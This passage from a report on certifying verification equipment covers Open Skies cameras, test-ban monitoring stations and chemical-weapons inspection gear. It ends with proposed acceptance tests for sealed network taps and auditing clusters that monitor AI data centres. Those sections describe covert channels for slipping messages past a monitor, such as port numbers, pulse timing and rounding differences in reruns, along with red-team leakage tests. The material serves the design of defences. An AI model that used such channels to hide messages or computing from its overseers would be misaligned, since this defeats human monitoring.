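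As a further safeguard, the observing team disclosed its route about 24 hours before the flight, which gave the host time to put sensitive equipment under cover. A warhead's owner has neither safeguard, because the inspectors have come to measure the object it wants to hide. Open Skies is therefore good evidence that states can agree on performance limits and test them, but weak evidence about equipment whose raw data one side must never see.

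The members approved aircraft by type, so an owner with several aircraft of the same type and identical sensors needed to present only one. If another state later suspected that a sensor no longer matched the certified one, the owner had to fix the problem and, on request, prove the fix on a demonstration flight. New sensors had to be certified separately.

Members used the long wait for ratification to practise, making about 400 trial flights before the treaty entered into force. At a full rehearsal near Cologne in June 1997, 40 observers tested 24 combinations of sensor, film, filter and altitude on a German aircraft, and all 24 passed. Members then completed four certification events between April and July 2002 and approved aircraft for 16 states. By then they had settled the limits and rehearsed the methods, and the consensus rule caused no serious delay.

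### Admitting digital cameras

The treaty specified black-and-white film for its optical cameras, but commercial aerial photography began switching to digital cameras in 2000. The drafters had prepared for such changes by letting the commission update the permitted sensors without a treaty amendment, which national parliaments would have had to ratify. However, the commission decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as the absence of any objection.

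A working group took up digital cameras in 2006. It needed four years of discussion and practical tests to overcome the members' reservations, which were mainly Russian, according to Spitzer's *Open Skies in Turbulence*. In May 2010 the commission admitted digital cameras with up to five colour channels, including near-infrared, and classed them as video cameras, a category the treaty already had.

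Digital pictures needed new tests because they are easier to copy and conceal than film. *Cooperative transparency* (Spitzer 2019) describes the procedure the members worked out. After a flight, both sides watch as technicians convert the raw data into an agreed format, copy the result, check the copies, erase the raw data and check the erasure. The owner must document the software for all members. Certification grew to five steps: long flight tests by the owner, extensive documents, a demonstration for the other states, a meeting to settle remaining questions, and the formal certification event.

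The limit on sharpness stayed at 30 centimetres, but a picture's usefulness also depends on other properties. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) describes the modernisation as largely a change of medium that brings no additional capabilities. Spitzer disagrees in part, because colour and digital processing give analysts more to work with. Near-infrared images, for example, can reveal camouflage made of cut vegetation. The negotiators of 1992 limited the property that mattered most in film cameras, so a newer camera could stay within the limit and still provide more information.

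Russia presented the first digital system in 2013, an array of forty small cameras built with consumer lenses and sensor chips. The United States took eight months to sign the certification document. Spitzer attributes the delay to American agencies suspicious of how much the camera might collect. The officials who prevailed argued that 30-centimetre resolution from a digital camera was equivalent to the same resolution from film. The system was certified in 2014, and Russia first used it on an observation flight that July.

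The argument returned in February 2016, when Russia announced that it would put a digital sensor on its Tu-154 aircraft. Pentagon officials and members of Congress warned that this would give Russia an information advantage (Defense News, 2018). The treaty's members nevertheless approved the forty-lens camera for two Russian aircraft that year, according to *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018).

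### The refusal of September 2018

In September 2018, representatives of 23 states went to Kubinka, near Moscow, to certify a new Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, which carried the same camera. On 11 September, every delegation except the American one signed the final document.

Sergei Ryzhkov, who headed the Russian centre responsible for such treaties, called the refusal a breach. He said the head of the American delegation had cited direct instructions from Washington and given no reasons. A week later Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a Senate committee that the government had needed to consult more technical experts. On 19 September the United States told the other members that it would sign. A State Department official then said an extensive review with experts from allied and partner countries had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor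 met all the treaty's requirements. Reif dates the signing to 24 September, at a meeting of the commission. Spitzer gives the date as 26 September and says the reasons for the delay never became public.

The American explanation is possible, since the aircraft was new. But the camera had already been certified on other aircraft, and its lowest certified heights on the three Russian aircraft types differed by only 80 metres. Some American politicians also had reasons unrelated to the camera. Senator Tom Cotton responded to the Russian complaint by pointing to Russia's restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and said the United States should leave the treaty.

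Russia's charge of a breach is hard to support from the text. Under Annex D, an aircraft "shall be deemed to be certified unless" the participating states cannot agree on the report. If they cannot, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they resolve the issue. This gives every participating state a veto, although the wording resembles automatic approval. The annex sets no deadline for agreement and does not require an objecting state to identify a failed test, whereas the protocol for underground nuclear tests set a deadline and required reasons. Open Skies instead limits the veto to states that attend the certification. If no other state attends, the owner completes it alone.

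The delay of about two weeks did little harm. No treaty flights took place in 2018 because Georgia would not approve the annual allocation of flights, which included a Russian flight over its territory. Russia also still had older certified aircraft. The agreed limits may have helped to end the dispute, since a government that could not point to a failed measurement could give little public reason for delay except that its experts were still checking. But the limits did not prevent the eight-month delay of 2013–14.

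### Four ways to approve a device

Consensus is one of several possible rules for signing off equipment. The refusal at Kubinka gives a rough comparison:

| Rule | Who can stop approval | Likely result at Kubinka |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any participating state | Delay until the United States signed |
| Majority vote | Half the participants or more | Approval on 11 September, by 22 to 1 |
| Independent laboratory | The laboratory | Approval if the laboratory's measurements met the limits |
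| Automatic approval unless the device failed a stated test | A state that can identify the failure | Approval when the time for objections ran out |

A majority vote would have been the quickest way to decide, but Russia is unlikely to have accepted it. In 2019, 27 of the treaty's 34 members belonged to NATO, so the alliance could have outvoted Russia on every aircraft. An outvoted host would have had to admit equipment it thought was being used to spy on it, or leave the treaty, which any member could do on six months' notice. In an agreement between two states, a majority requires both votes, so it is the same as consensus.

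An independent laboratory would keep politics out of the measurement. It would be well suited to the Open Skies tests, which consist of flying over a target and reading the bars. But both sides would have to trust the laboratory's staff and instruments, and a host with secrets to protect might object to a third party learning how its equipment works. A state worried about hidden functions would still want to examine the equipment itself.

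Past treaties give some guide to when states accept an outside body. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied them in 47.4 per cent of cases. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral body avoids the need to coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and that its findings are harder for governments to dismiss as political. They recommend a new inspectorate for any AI treaty with many members.

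The figures come from a two-day research event and cover who carries out inspections, not who approves the equipment. The two can differ, as they did under Open Skies, whose members inspected each other but approved aircraft collectively. Even in the larger treaties, institutions supplied the inspectors in slightly less than half of cases. The data therefore make an independent laboratory look plausible for a treaty with many members, but there is very little precedent for one in an agreement between two rivals.

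Automatic approval works best when the criteria are fixed in advance. A state would have a set period to object by naming the test the device had failed. Otherwise, the approval would take effect. Open Skies already had a similar rule for people. Each state circulated a list of up to 400 inspectors and crew, and anyone another state did not reject within 30 days counted as accepted. However, a state could reject a person without giving a reason, and could change its mind later.

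This rule is risky because the host has to accept whatever the tests do not cover. In 2013, the American agencies worried about what the Russian camera could collect, and a 30-centimetre limit would not have given them grounds to object. A government might also have secret intelligence that a device contains a hidden function, and be unable to say so without exposing its source. One compromise would be to let each state suspend an approval once, for perhaps 30 days, while it runs further tests. That would have been long enough for the American review in 2018 and would have ruled out the eight-month wait. Delays of eight months matter more for AI, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the two American Open Skies aircraft dated from the 1960s.

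States also have to be willing to act on a default. Under the treaty's default for allocating flights, a state kept its share from the previous year if the members could not agree on a new one within three weeks. Flights still stopped in 2018, and resumed the next year only after Russia dropped its request to fly over Georgia. Consensus had failed in a similar way between January 2011 and July 2012, when a dispute between Greece and Turkey over whether an application from Cyprus belonged on the agenda largely paralysed the commission. Spitzer warned at the time that the dispute could block the decisions needed to certify Russia's new aircraft.

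### How the treaty lost its two largest members

The United States left the treaty in November 2020. On 15 January 2021, Russia announced that it would begin withdrawing too, though it said it might reverse the decision if the United States showed willingness to return (European Leadership Network, *Open Skies in the Arctic*, 2021). The United States did not rejoin, and Russia left that December.

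The United States had for years accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions, and Russia had accused the United States of restricting them over Hawaii. Those disputes were about where aircraft could fly, so better rules for approving cameras would not have settled them. Germany had meanwhile spent around €120 million on a new Open Skies aircraft with the range to fly far beyond the Urals, and planned to have it certified in autumn 2020. Russia's obligation to admit the aircraft ended little more than a year after that planned date.

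## Certifying equipment before a treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Unlike Open Skies, it has never entered into force, but engineers have been building monitoring stations for it and getting them certified since 2000.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is meant to run the treaty's verification, does not formally exist yet. A Preparatory Commission of the 187 signatory states does the work under the same name, with a permanent staff of about 340 called the Provisional Technical Secretariat. The treaty will enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them had not done so by August 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according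 to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44.

### Where the station requirements sit

The treaty contains very little technical detail. Article IV of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO, 2022) names four kinds of monitoring: seismic, for shaking in the ground; hydroacoustic, for sound in the oceans; infrasound, for sound in the air too low to hear; and radionuclide, for radioactive dust and gas. It also requires the verification system to be able to do its job on the day the treaty enters into force, which gave the signatories a legal reason to start building it early.

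A protocol attached to the treaty sets the size of each network and lists its stations. It also obliges the host state to let the secretariat check the equipment, and to change anything that doesn't meet the agreed requirements. The protocol leaves the requirements themselves to an operational manual for each technology, so engineers can revise a figure without reopening the treaty.

The treaty's members are supposed to adopt these manuals at their first conference, which cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, so the manuals are still drafts. The secretariat uses them anyway. *Advancements in Quality Assurance for the Comprehensive Nuclear-test-ban Treaty International Monitoring System* says the requirements for setting up stations and checking their performance come from the draft manuals. The infrasound manual, which also contains the rules for certification, had reached its sixth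 revision by the time of *Assurance Infrastructure of IMS Infrasound Measurements* (2019). The secretariat also wrote down how it would certify stations before it had certified any, in the UN's four-page *Procedures for IMS station certification* (May 1999).

### One station, from cargo ship to certificate

The most recent station to pass certification is IS54, an infrasound station at an American research base near the tip of the Antarctic Peninsula. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the university's engineers, who run 21 other stations in the network, spent several years designing it. They shipped about eight tons of equipment through the Falkland Islands, crossed from Argentina by sailboat, and installed the station in 20 days. It has sensors at four sites, with lines radiating from each to reduce wind noise.

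IS54 began sending data to Vienna in March 2026, and the testing phase followed. The secretariat assesses a new station, tests and evaluates it, and then decides whether to certify it. CTBTO (2024) groups the manual's requirements under availability, surety (confidence that the data are genuine) and quality. To provide surety, each station digitally signs its data, and its equipment enclosures have devices that detect tampering (CTBTO, *International Monitoring System*).

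Many of the quality requirements are numbers that two examiners could check and agree on. These are some typical minimums:

| Property | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Seismometer's own noise | At least 10 decibels below the quietest natural background at the site |
| Range of signals a seismic station can record | At least 120 decibels |
| Clock at a seismic station | Accurate to 10 milliseconds |
| Clocks within one seismic array | Within 1 millisecond of each other |
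| Time online | 98 per cent |

A range of 120 decibels means that the largest ground movement the station can record is a million times the smallest. The noise limit is relative to the background at each station, because a fixed limit would be too strict near a city or too lax in a desert. Instrument noise ten decibels below the background has a tenth of its power, so it adds little to the recording.

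The difficult requirement for IS54 was to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which allows about a week of failures a year. The station runs on solar panels and batteries in a place with very little winter sun. The engineers made it work on half the power that other sites use. When the secretariat certified the station on 5 October, it had seven months of data to consider, including data from the darkest part of the year.

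Here, "certification" means that the secretariat, acting for all the members, satisfies itself that a station owned and operated by the host state works and that its data are genuine. Warhead specialists would call most of that authentication. The standard leaves some room for judgment. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) defines a certified station as one that meets all the relevant specifications, but the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) describes it as one that the examiners judge to meet them "substantially". The secretariat makes that judgment itself, whereas Open Skies asked every government to sign.

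At the end of 2025, 293 of the network's 321 planned stations and 14 of its 16 planned laboratories were certified. Station IS54 has been certified since. The National Research Council counted three certified stations in October 2000 and 264 in February 2011, an increase of about 25 a year. The pace since then has been about two a year, because the remaining sites are the hardest to reach or the most politically disputed. China and the United States have signed but not ratified the treaty, and both host certified stations.

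A certificate doesn't guarantee that a station will keep performing. In 2024, average data availability for the certified networks ranged from 84 per cent for auxiliary seismic stations to 97.5 per cent for infrasound, according to the CTBTO. If the secretariat used the same definition of availability as the 98 per cent rule, every network's average fell short.

### An equipment list that nobody can approve yet

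Once the treaty is in force, a member can ask for an on-site inspection if the stations detect something suspicious. Up to 40 inspectors would then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. They could bring only approved types of equipment.

Under the protocol, the members' first conference approves the list. Any member may propose items, and the specifications must take account of safety and confidentiality where inspectors are likely to use the equipment. Before an inspection, the secretariat certifies that each item has been properly calibrated, maintained and protected, and attaches documents and seals to prove it.

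When the team arrives, the host may check, with inspectors present, that the equipment has this approval and certification. It may exclude any equipment that doesn't, or that falls outside the mandate for that inspection, but it must let the rest in. It must also get the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, which leaves no time for a private, 30-day examination like the one the protocol on underground nuclear tests allows. A host worried about what an instrument might reveal therefore has to persuade the other members when they draw up the list.

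The drafting has been slow. Experts first worked on equipment specifications in June 2000. Eleven years later, six groups met in Baden, Austria, to redo the part of the list covering the first phase of an inspection. They filled in a table with each item's description, operational requirements and technical specifications, and how the secretariat should calibrate and certify it (Sweeney, 2011, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19*). The entries for cameras, position-finding equipment and the seismometers that detect aftershocks were fairly complete. The entries for radiation surveys and for multispectral imaging, which photographs the ground in several bands of light, still needed considerable work.

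With the cameras, the function outlasted the product that first performed it. In 1998 the experts discussed film cameras and instant cameras, which print a picture on the spot. By 2011 digital cameras had replaced both. The group dropped the instant camera from its work because the screen on a digital camera serves the same purpose.

Some of the equipment still doesn't exist in usable form. An underground nuclear explosion turns calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37, a radioactive gas that is otherwise rare, so detecting it would be strong evidence of such an explosion. In late 2024, the CTBTO ordered a prototype system for measuring argon-37, which was still at the design stage a year later. The inspection manual is still a draft. In November 2025, ten experts made the first systematic comparison between that draft and the secretariat's own working documents on inspections.

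Meanwhile, the signatories use the draft list for training and exercises. In 2025, 45 experts from 21 states practised with the equipment at a centre near Vienna. These exercises give governments some familiarity with the equipment, but no government has promised to admit any of it.

### Why the stations went faster

The clearest difference is that everybody knew what the stations were for. The protocol specifies their technologies and locations, and a seismometer does the same job every day. An inspection team might have to search a desert, a mine or a mountain range, and the equipment it needs depends on how it plans to search. Sweeney says the list had gaps partly because there was no agreed "concept of operations", a description of how inspectors would use the equipment. The items with the best-developed concepts were also the most complete. His other two reasons are that some technologies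 were less mature and that the right experts were not always present.

The stations support the point about maturity, that an agreed function helps only if somebody can build a machine that performs it. Forty of the radionuclide stations must also be able to detect radioactive noble gases, which can leak from an underground explosion. The purpose of those detectors is as settled as that of the rest of the network, yet only 26 of the 40 (65 per cent) had passed by the end of 2025, compared with 91 per cent of stations overall.

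Secrecy is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The stations were easier to accept because they record movements of the earth, sea and air and share the results with every signatory, whereas inspectors might be working next to a military base. At the Baden workshop, Mohammad Zahmatkesh raised the question of "blinding" instruments so that they measure only what they should. But if secrecy were the main obstacle, cameras should have been among the hardest items to specify, and they were among the easiest. Secrecy may matter more when governments have to approve the list, which they have not yet done.

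The stations' openness also protects them against cheating. A host could tamper with its own station, but *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that the stations' coverage overlaps. In 2006, 22 seismic stations helped locate North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2017, 189 helped locate its sixth, partly because the network had grown and partly because the explosion was much larger. Silencing one station would not have hidden either test, so the members had less need to search each station for hidden functions.

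The same secretariat works on both the stations and the inspections, so having a standing technical body cannot by itself explain the difference. The secretariat has more authority over the stations. The resolution that set up the Preparatory Commission required the Commission to test the stations and operate them provisionally until their formal commissioning. It also required the Commission to buy and test the equipment needed for inspections and to prepare the equipment list, but that list remains a draft until the first conference approves it.

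Money mattered as well, though it is hard to say how much. The Commission's budgets from 1997 to 2025 came to about $3.1 billion, of which about $558 million went into installing and upgrading stations, or very roughly $1.9 million for each certified station. Without a matching figure for inspection equipment, the two cannot be compared directly. The two seismic networks offer a partial test of whether funding affected certification. The Commission pays to run the primary stations and host states pay to run the auxiliary ones, but almost the same share of each is certified (45 of 50 primary and 110 of 120 auxiliary). Who pays the running costs seems to have made little difference to certification, although seven of the eight stations that were finished but uncertified at the end of 2025 were auxiliary.

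The stations were also useful immediately. Governments received data on all six North Korean tests, and 22 states have agreements to use the network for tsunami warnings. But nobody can request an inspection until the treaty is in force, so an item missing from the equipment list inconveniences only the people who run exercises.

### The chemical weapons list

The experts in Baden took the format of their table from the inspectors' equipment list under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention similarly requires a conference of its members to approve the list, but it has entered into force. A preparatory commission worked on the equipment before the convention took effect in April 1997, and the conference approved a first list the following month. Requiring a conference's approval need not cause a long delay, provided that the conference can meet.

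Under Part II of the convention's Verification Annex, the technical secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons prepares and updates the list, and the members approve it. The secretariat also calibrates and approves the individual instruments, keeps them in its custody and protects them against alteration. Because each entry on the list gives operational requirements and technical specifications, a new kind of instrument needs a new entry and the members' approval, but a newer model that fits an existing entry should not need another political decision.

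When the equipment arrives, the host may examine it in the inspectors' presence to check that each item is the one described in the documents and matches the approved description for that type of inspection. The host can refuse items that don't match or lack the secretariat's documents and identifying devices. The annex does not give the host the right to take an instrument away and dismantle it.

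The inspectors' main analytical instrument could reveal a chemical plant's commercial secrets, because it separates a sample into its ingredients and identifies each one. The inspectors can run it in a blinded mode, in which the software reports only substances that match an agreed library. This information barrier is in routine international use, but it is fairly weak by the standards of warhead inspections, since the full measurement exists inside a computer that belongs to the inspectors. A government would be unlikely to accept that risk for a weapon design, even though a chemical company may accept it for a recipe.

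### Which parts of a standby arrangement could work

The test-ban stations are strong evidence that states can agree on technical criteria early, keep them in manuals below the level of the treaty, and let a permanent staff decide whether each installation passes. They also show that certification can begin before the criteria are final, since nearly 300 stations have passed under draft criteria that no conference has adopted. Governments that have not ratified the treaty still took part.

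The treaty also has a rule for adding stations. Once it is in force, any member may ask the secretariat to certify one of its national stations against the existing manual, at the member's own expense. A station that passes can become a "cooperating national facility" whose data supplement the main network. This is close to admitting a tool because it has passed tests agreed beforehand, but the final step is political, since the members' Executive Council must agree to the designation.

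For portable equipment, the chemical weapons list is a better model than the test-ban list. Members approve descriptions of the equipment, the secretariat approves individual instruments, and the host checks at the border that each instrument matches its description. The test-ban list has the same design but depends on a conference that may never meet. Drafters of a future agreement could avoid this problem by letting the preparatory body approve equipment provisionally, with each approval remaining valid until the first conference changes it. They would also save time by agreeing on how inspectors will use a tool before they debate its specifications.

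None of this required a host to trust a machine with its most sensitive secrets, or a monitor to accept a result it couldn't check another way. A network tap in a data centre could have a function as fixed as a seismometer's, and its makers could write the requirements just as early. But when a seismic station fails to report an explosion, records from dozens of others can expose the failure. A single tap has no such check, so its acceptance tests will have to be much more thorough.

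## Writing acceptance tests for devices that record AI computing

A network tap lacks an independent check, so Cankaya proposes that the host and the monitor process the same traffic on separate machines and compare the results.

### What a tap must establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking the work a host declares and making sure the host does no other work. A tap can help show that the host described its work truthfully and that nothing else left the building. It cannot show whether the work was allowed, and it is no use against a data centre that nobody has found.

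The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe must send the monitor only hashes and stop the host from smuggling out the results of secret work. It must also fit existing sites with 100,000 or more AI chips and handle millions of packets (the small units of data that networks send) every second.

Cankaya thinks coarser measurements, such as the total number of calculations or the share of time spent on training, would reveal little about whether a host had used a model for something forbidden. The records must therefore be detailed enough to identify each run of a model.

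The design assumes that both sides are hostile governments with the best hackers in the world, and that a cheater wants to stay undetected. The second assumption makes the monitor's job much easier, because a cheater has to evade every check. Cankaya concedes that an attacker could rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment. The second assumption also fails for a state that is ready to abandon the agreement.

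### From a customer's question to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The question and the answer pass through the tap along with file transfers, maintenance traffic and other customers' data. The tap does not distinguish between them. It computes a hash for each group of packets and sends the hashes down a fibre to both parties. It adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message. Instead, each party records when each hash arrives.

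The host recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest that lists what each series of hashes represents. The manifest helps the monitor choose what to examine, but the monitor does not have to trust it.

Later, the monitor picks some hashes and sends its choice into the auditing environment over a one-way link. The host must supply the matching data and the technical details needed to repeat the work. The auditing environment contains at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the host, one by the monitor and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, checks it against the hashes, reruns the work and checks whether the work complied. A result leaves the environment only if the clusters' findings match. If the work complied, the result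 can be just the list of hashes checked.

Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which an audit can go wrong:

- The host cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash. The host has failed the audit.
- The rerun gives a different output. The host may have described the work falsely, or there may be a technical fault, so the parties investigate.
- The clusters disagree. Nothing leaves the room, and the parties investigate the disagreement.

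Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, which means that the design still lacks a rule for who decides.

The tap is deliberately simple, with circuits that nobody can reprogram. All the complicated software is in the auditing environment, which handles only a small sample and can work slowly. The monitor can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to guess what future software might detect.

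### How glass replaces a trusted chip

The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together so light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. A splitter on the monitor's line gives the host an exact copy of everything the tap sends.

A dishonest tap could still send a hidden message by slightly changing the light's polarisation or the timing of the pulses. The hashes therefore pass through the host's repeater, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then sends out new light on its own schedule. The repeater might alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the repeater's output to the monitor's device for comparison.

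The host could also hide messages in packet headers, which contain addressing information. When a program in the data centre opens a connection, it typically chooses one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits of hidden data. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, a device called an active warden overwrites such fields. Some of the new values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. But a party that chose these values alone could hide a message in them, so each party's device commits to a random number before either reveals one. The warden then combines the two numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one party was honest.

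This leaves only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures for both sides to inspect. The design is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter" after the glass fibre that separates the two sides' electronics. If a proper inspection would destroy an optical part, the parties can install a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

The monitor's machines handle the host's secrets. Its hashing device receives the traffic itself, often unencrypted, and its cluster in the auditing environment works on the AI model. The host can accept this while the machines stay sealed inside its building, but it is unlikely ever to let them leave. The monitor therefore probably cannot take its equipment back afterwards to check for tampering, so Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and random inspections instead.

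The tap must also be the only way for data to get out. Computers can leak signals through radio waves, power cables and heat. For the main data centre, Cankaya considers it much more practical to hold such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. The auditing environment needs stricter protection, because the monitor's programmable machines process the host's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. It might fill only three racks, which makes heavy guarding more realistic.

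### Specimen criteria for a tap

The criteria below follow from these requirements. Only the figures with a name beside them come from published proposals.

| Requirement | Protects | Test | Pass mark | Can the parties fix it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tap hashes every packet correctly | Monitor | Send known traffic at full speed and compare the hashes with a separate calculation | No missing or wrong hash in a trillion packets (illustration) | Yes |
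| Only hashes reach the monitor | Host | Recompute every hash from the host's copy | Every bit matches | Yes |
| Nobody can guess the data behind a hash | Host | Check how many packets each hash covers | At least 100 (example from Cankaya and colleagues) | Yes, with reviews as computers get faster |
| Headers and timing carry no hidden messages | Monitor | A red team inside tries to signal to a partner outside | Less than 1,000 bits a second (illustration) | The test, but not the figure |
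| Splitters and one-way links contain only optical parts | Both | Each side takes random samples to a laboratory | No unexplained part in 300 samples (illustration) | Yes |
| Customers still get prompt service | Host | Measure the added delay | No more than 100 milliseconds (illustration) | Yes |
| The whole installation is affordable | Host | Compare its cost with that of the monitored hardware | Below 10 per cent, ideally below 1 per cent (Cankaya) | Yes |

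Testers can run trials far faster here than with plutonium. A busy 100-gigabit link can carry about 62 million short packets a second, so a test of a trillion packets would take roughly four and a half hours. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no errors in that test would put the error rate below about three in a trillion.

The host also keeps recomputing the hashes for as long as the tap is in use, so it would catch a hidden switch that made the tap send something other than hashes after the tests ended.

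The number of packets per hash matters because a monitor could try to guess what the host's AI model wrote. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of around 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the monitor could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. A Bitcoin-mining chip can compute about 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step, a passage of *n* tokens has 1,000ⁿ plausible versions, and the chip could try them all within a month when *n* is below about 7. The researchers suggest grouping at least ten tokens per hash.

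Ten tokens is probably too few. A monitor with its own good language model might narrow the choice to 20 plausible tokens at each step. That would leave about 10 trillion possible ten-token sequences, which the same chip could try in a twentieth of a second. Unpredictable details in the data, such as timestamps, would make guessing harder, but the host would be unwise to depend on them. Hashing 100 packets together, which Cankaya and colleagues also suggest, is much safer, but the auditing environment must then reproduce all 100 packets to check a single hash.

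The limit on hidden messages is the hardest figure to agree on. At 1,000 bits a second, a host would need about 250 years to secretly send out a one-terabyte AI model. But it could send 11 megabytes of text a day, enough for several long books, and the result of a secret research project might be much shorter. Negotiators can agree on how a red team will measure leakage before they agree on an acceptable limit.

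Cost is easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000. At that price, 100,000 of them cost about $3.1 billion, and 1 per cent of that is $31 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic from a site that size would take about €22.5 million of hard drives. That would use most of the 1 per cent, not counting the cost of the taps. They assume extremely wasteful data handling, though, and expect that better methods could cut the storage by several orders of magnitude.

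### Specimen criteria for an auditing environment

Even a perfect tap would not close the largest leak, because it does not change the wording of the answers. AI chips round off their calculations, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Even an accurate rerun may therefore occasionally produce a different token. If the auditors tolerate such differences, a host can hide messages in them.

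Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the host controls every answer and the chips work at full capacity. A host that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about a kilobit a day.

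The remedy is to require an exact match. The host would have to record everything that affects the rounding, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya has written software that uses such details to reproduce the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, without the original type of chip. The software is a proof of concept and is not yet efficient.

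If the monitor needs fast AI chips for the reruns, it can use chips it doesn't trust. A small, simple computer that the monitor does trust gives them the inputs but withholds the host's claimed output, which a corrupt chip would need in order to fake a match.

| Requirement | Protects | Test | Pass mark | Can the parties fix it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host cannot substitute other records | Monitor | Submit missing, altered and swapped records | The clusters reject all of them | Yes |
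| Reruns reproduce the recorded output | Both | Rerun honest work, then work with false descriptions | Every bit of the honest work matches, and all 300 false descriptions fail (illustration) | For small models, but large ones need trials |
| Only the agreed verdict leaves | Host | A red team in control of the monitor's cluster tries to send out a planted secret | Nothing recovered in 300 attempts (illustration) | The test, but not the number of attempts |
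| The clusters give the same verdict | Both | Give them identical records, some of them damaged | Fewer than one disagreement in 10,000 audits (illustration) | No, trials must come first |
| Auditors check enough records | Monitor | Count the completed audits | 3,000 clean samples, to limit false records to 0.1 per cent (Cankaya) | The formula, but not the limit |

These tests have an advantage over warhead trials, where no harmless object closely resembles a real warhead. Testers can load the auditing environment with a published AI model and invented customer records. The machines would process these the same way as secret ones, so the error rates should carry over fairly well to real use. A red team can also attack as aggressively as it likes without risking real secrets.

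The table omits whether the work complied with the agreement, since that depends on the rule and on the inspector model applying it. It also cannot reduce leakage to zero, because a dishonest cluster could disagree on purpose and so pass one bit to the monitor. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a budget for faults.

A pass mark needs to specify the period over which samples are drawn. Three thousand clean samples cannot rule out that 0.1 per cent of records are false. If records correspond evenly to computing, that is the share produced by 200 chips in a 200,000-chip data centre. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach that limit, so 200 could reach it in about two months. A monitor that drew 3,000 samples in total over those two months would have a 5 per cent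 chance of missing the run, while one that drew 3,000 every day would almost certainly find it.

Both calculations assume that secret work leaves false records. Work that sends nothing out leaves no record to sample, and Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their tap blocks the export of results but does not directly prevent the computing. To detect hidden computing, the monitor has to check whether the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were busy. Cankaya suggests comparing the reruns with what the hardware could have produced, and perhaps also filling the chips' memory with random data to show that nothing else is stored there. An acceptance criterion for this accounting would need an agreed figure for normal idle time, which nobody can set without measurements from working data centres.

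As an alternative to the auditing environment, Cankaya suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the host prove that it ran a computation correctly without giving the monitor's machines any data. In one published experiment, proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on one chip. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to limit false records to 0.028 per cent. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result. The main obstacle is again rounding, because these proofs use whole numbers and cannot easily reproduce an AI chip's exact arithmetic. If engineers solve this problem, most of the criteria in the table above will become unnecessary.

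### Chips that both sides would trust

The rival approach does the checking in hardware that both parties accept, inside or next to the AI chip. One version is the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip. The chip encrypts data before sending it to ordinary memory, so the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key built in at the factory. A remote monitor can check the signature to learn which program the chip started.

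Gloria Z (2026) argues for building on this technology in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Companies already want it because it lets them promise customers that nobody can read their conversations with an AI model. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for such services. The check that a customer's software makes before connecting is very similar to the one an auditor would need. Governments might therefore be able to add a list of checks to equipment that companies are installing anyway, instead of persuading them to buy something new.

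*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that built-in checks could also leave the smallest margin of error in the long run, because they give the most direct view of what a chip is doing.

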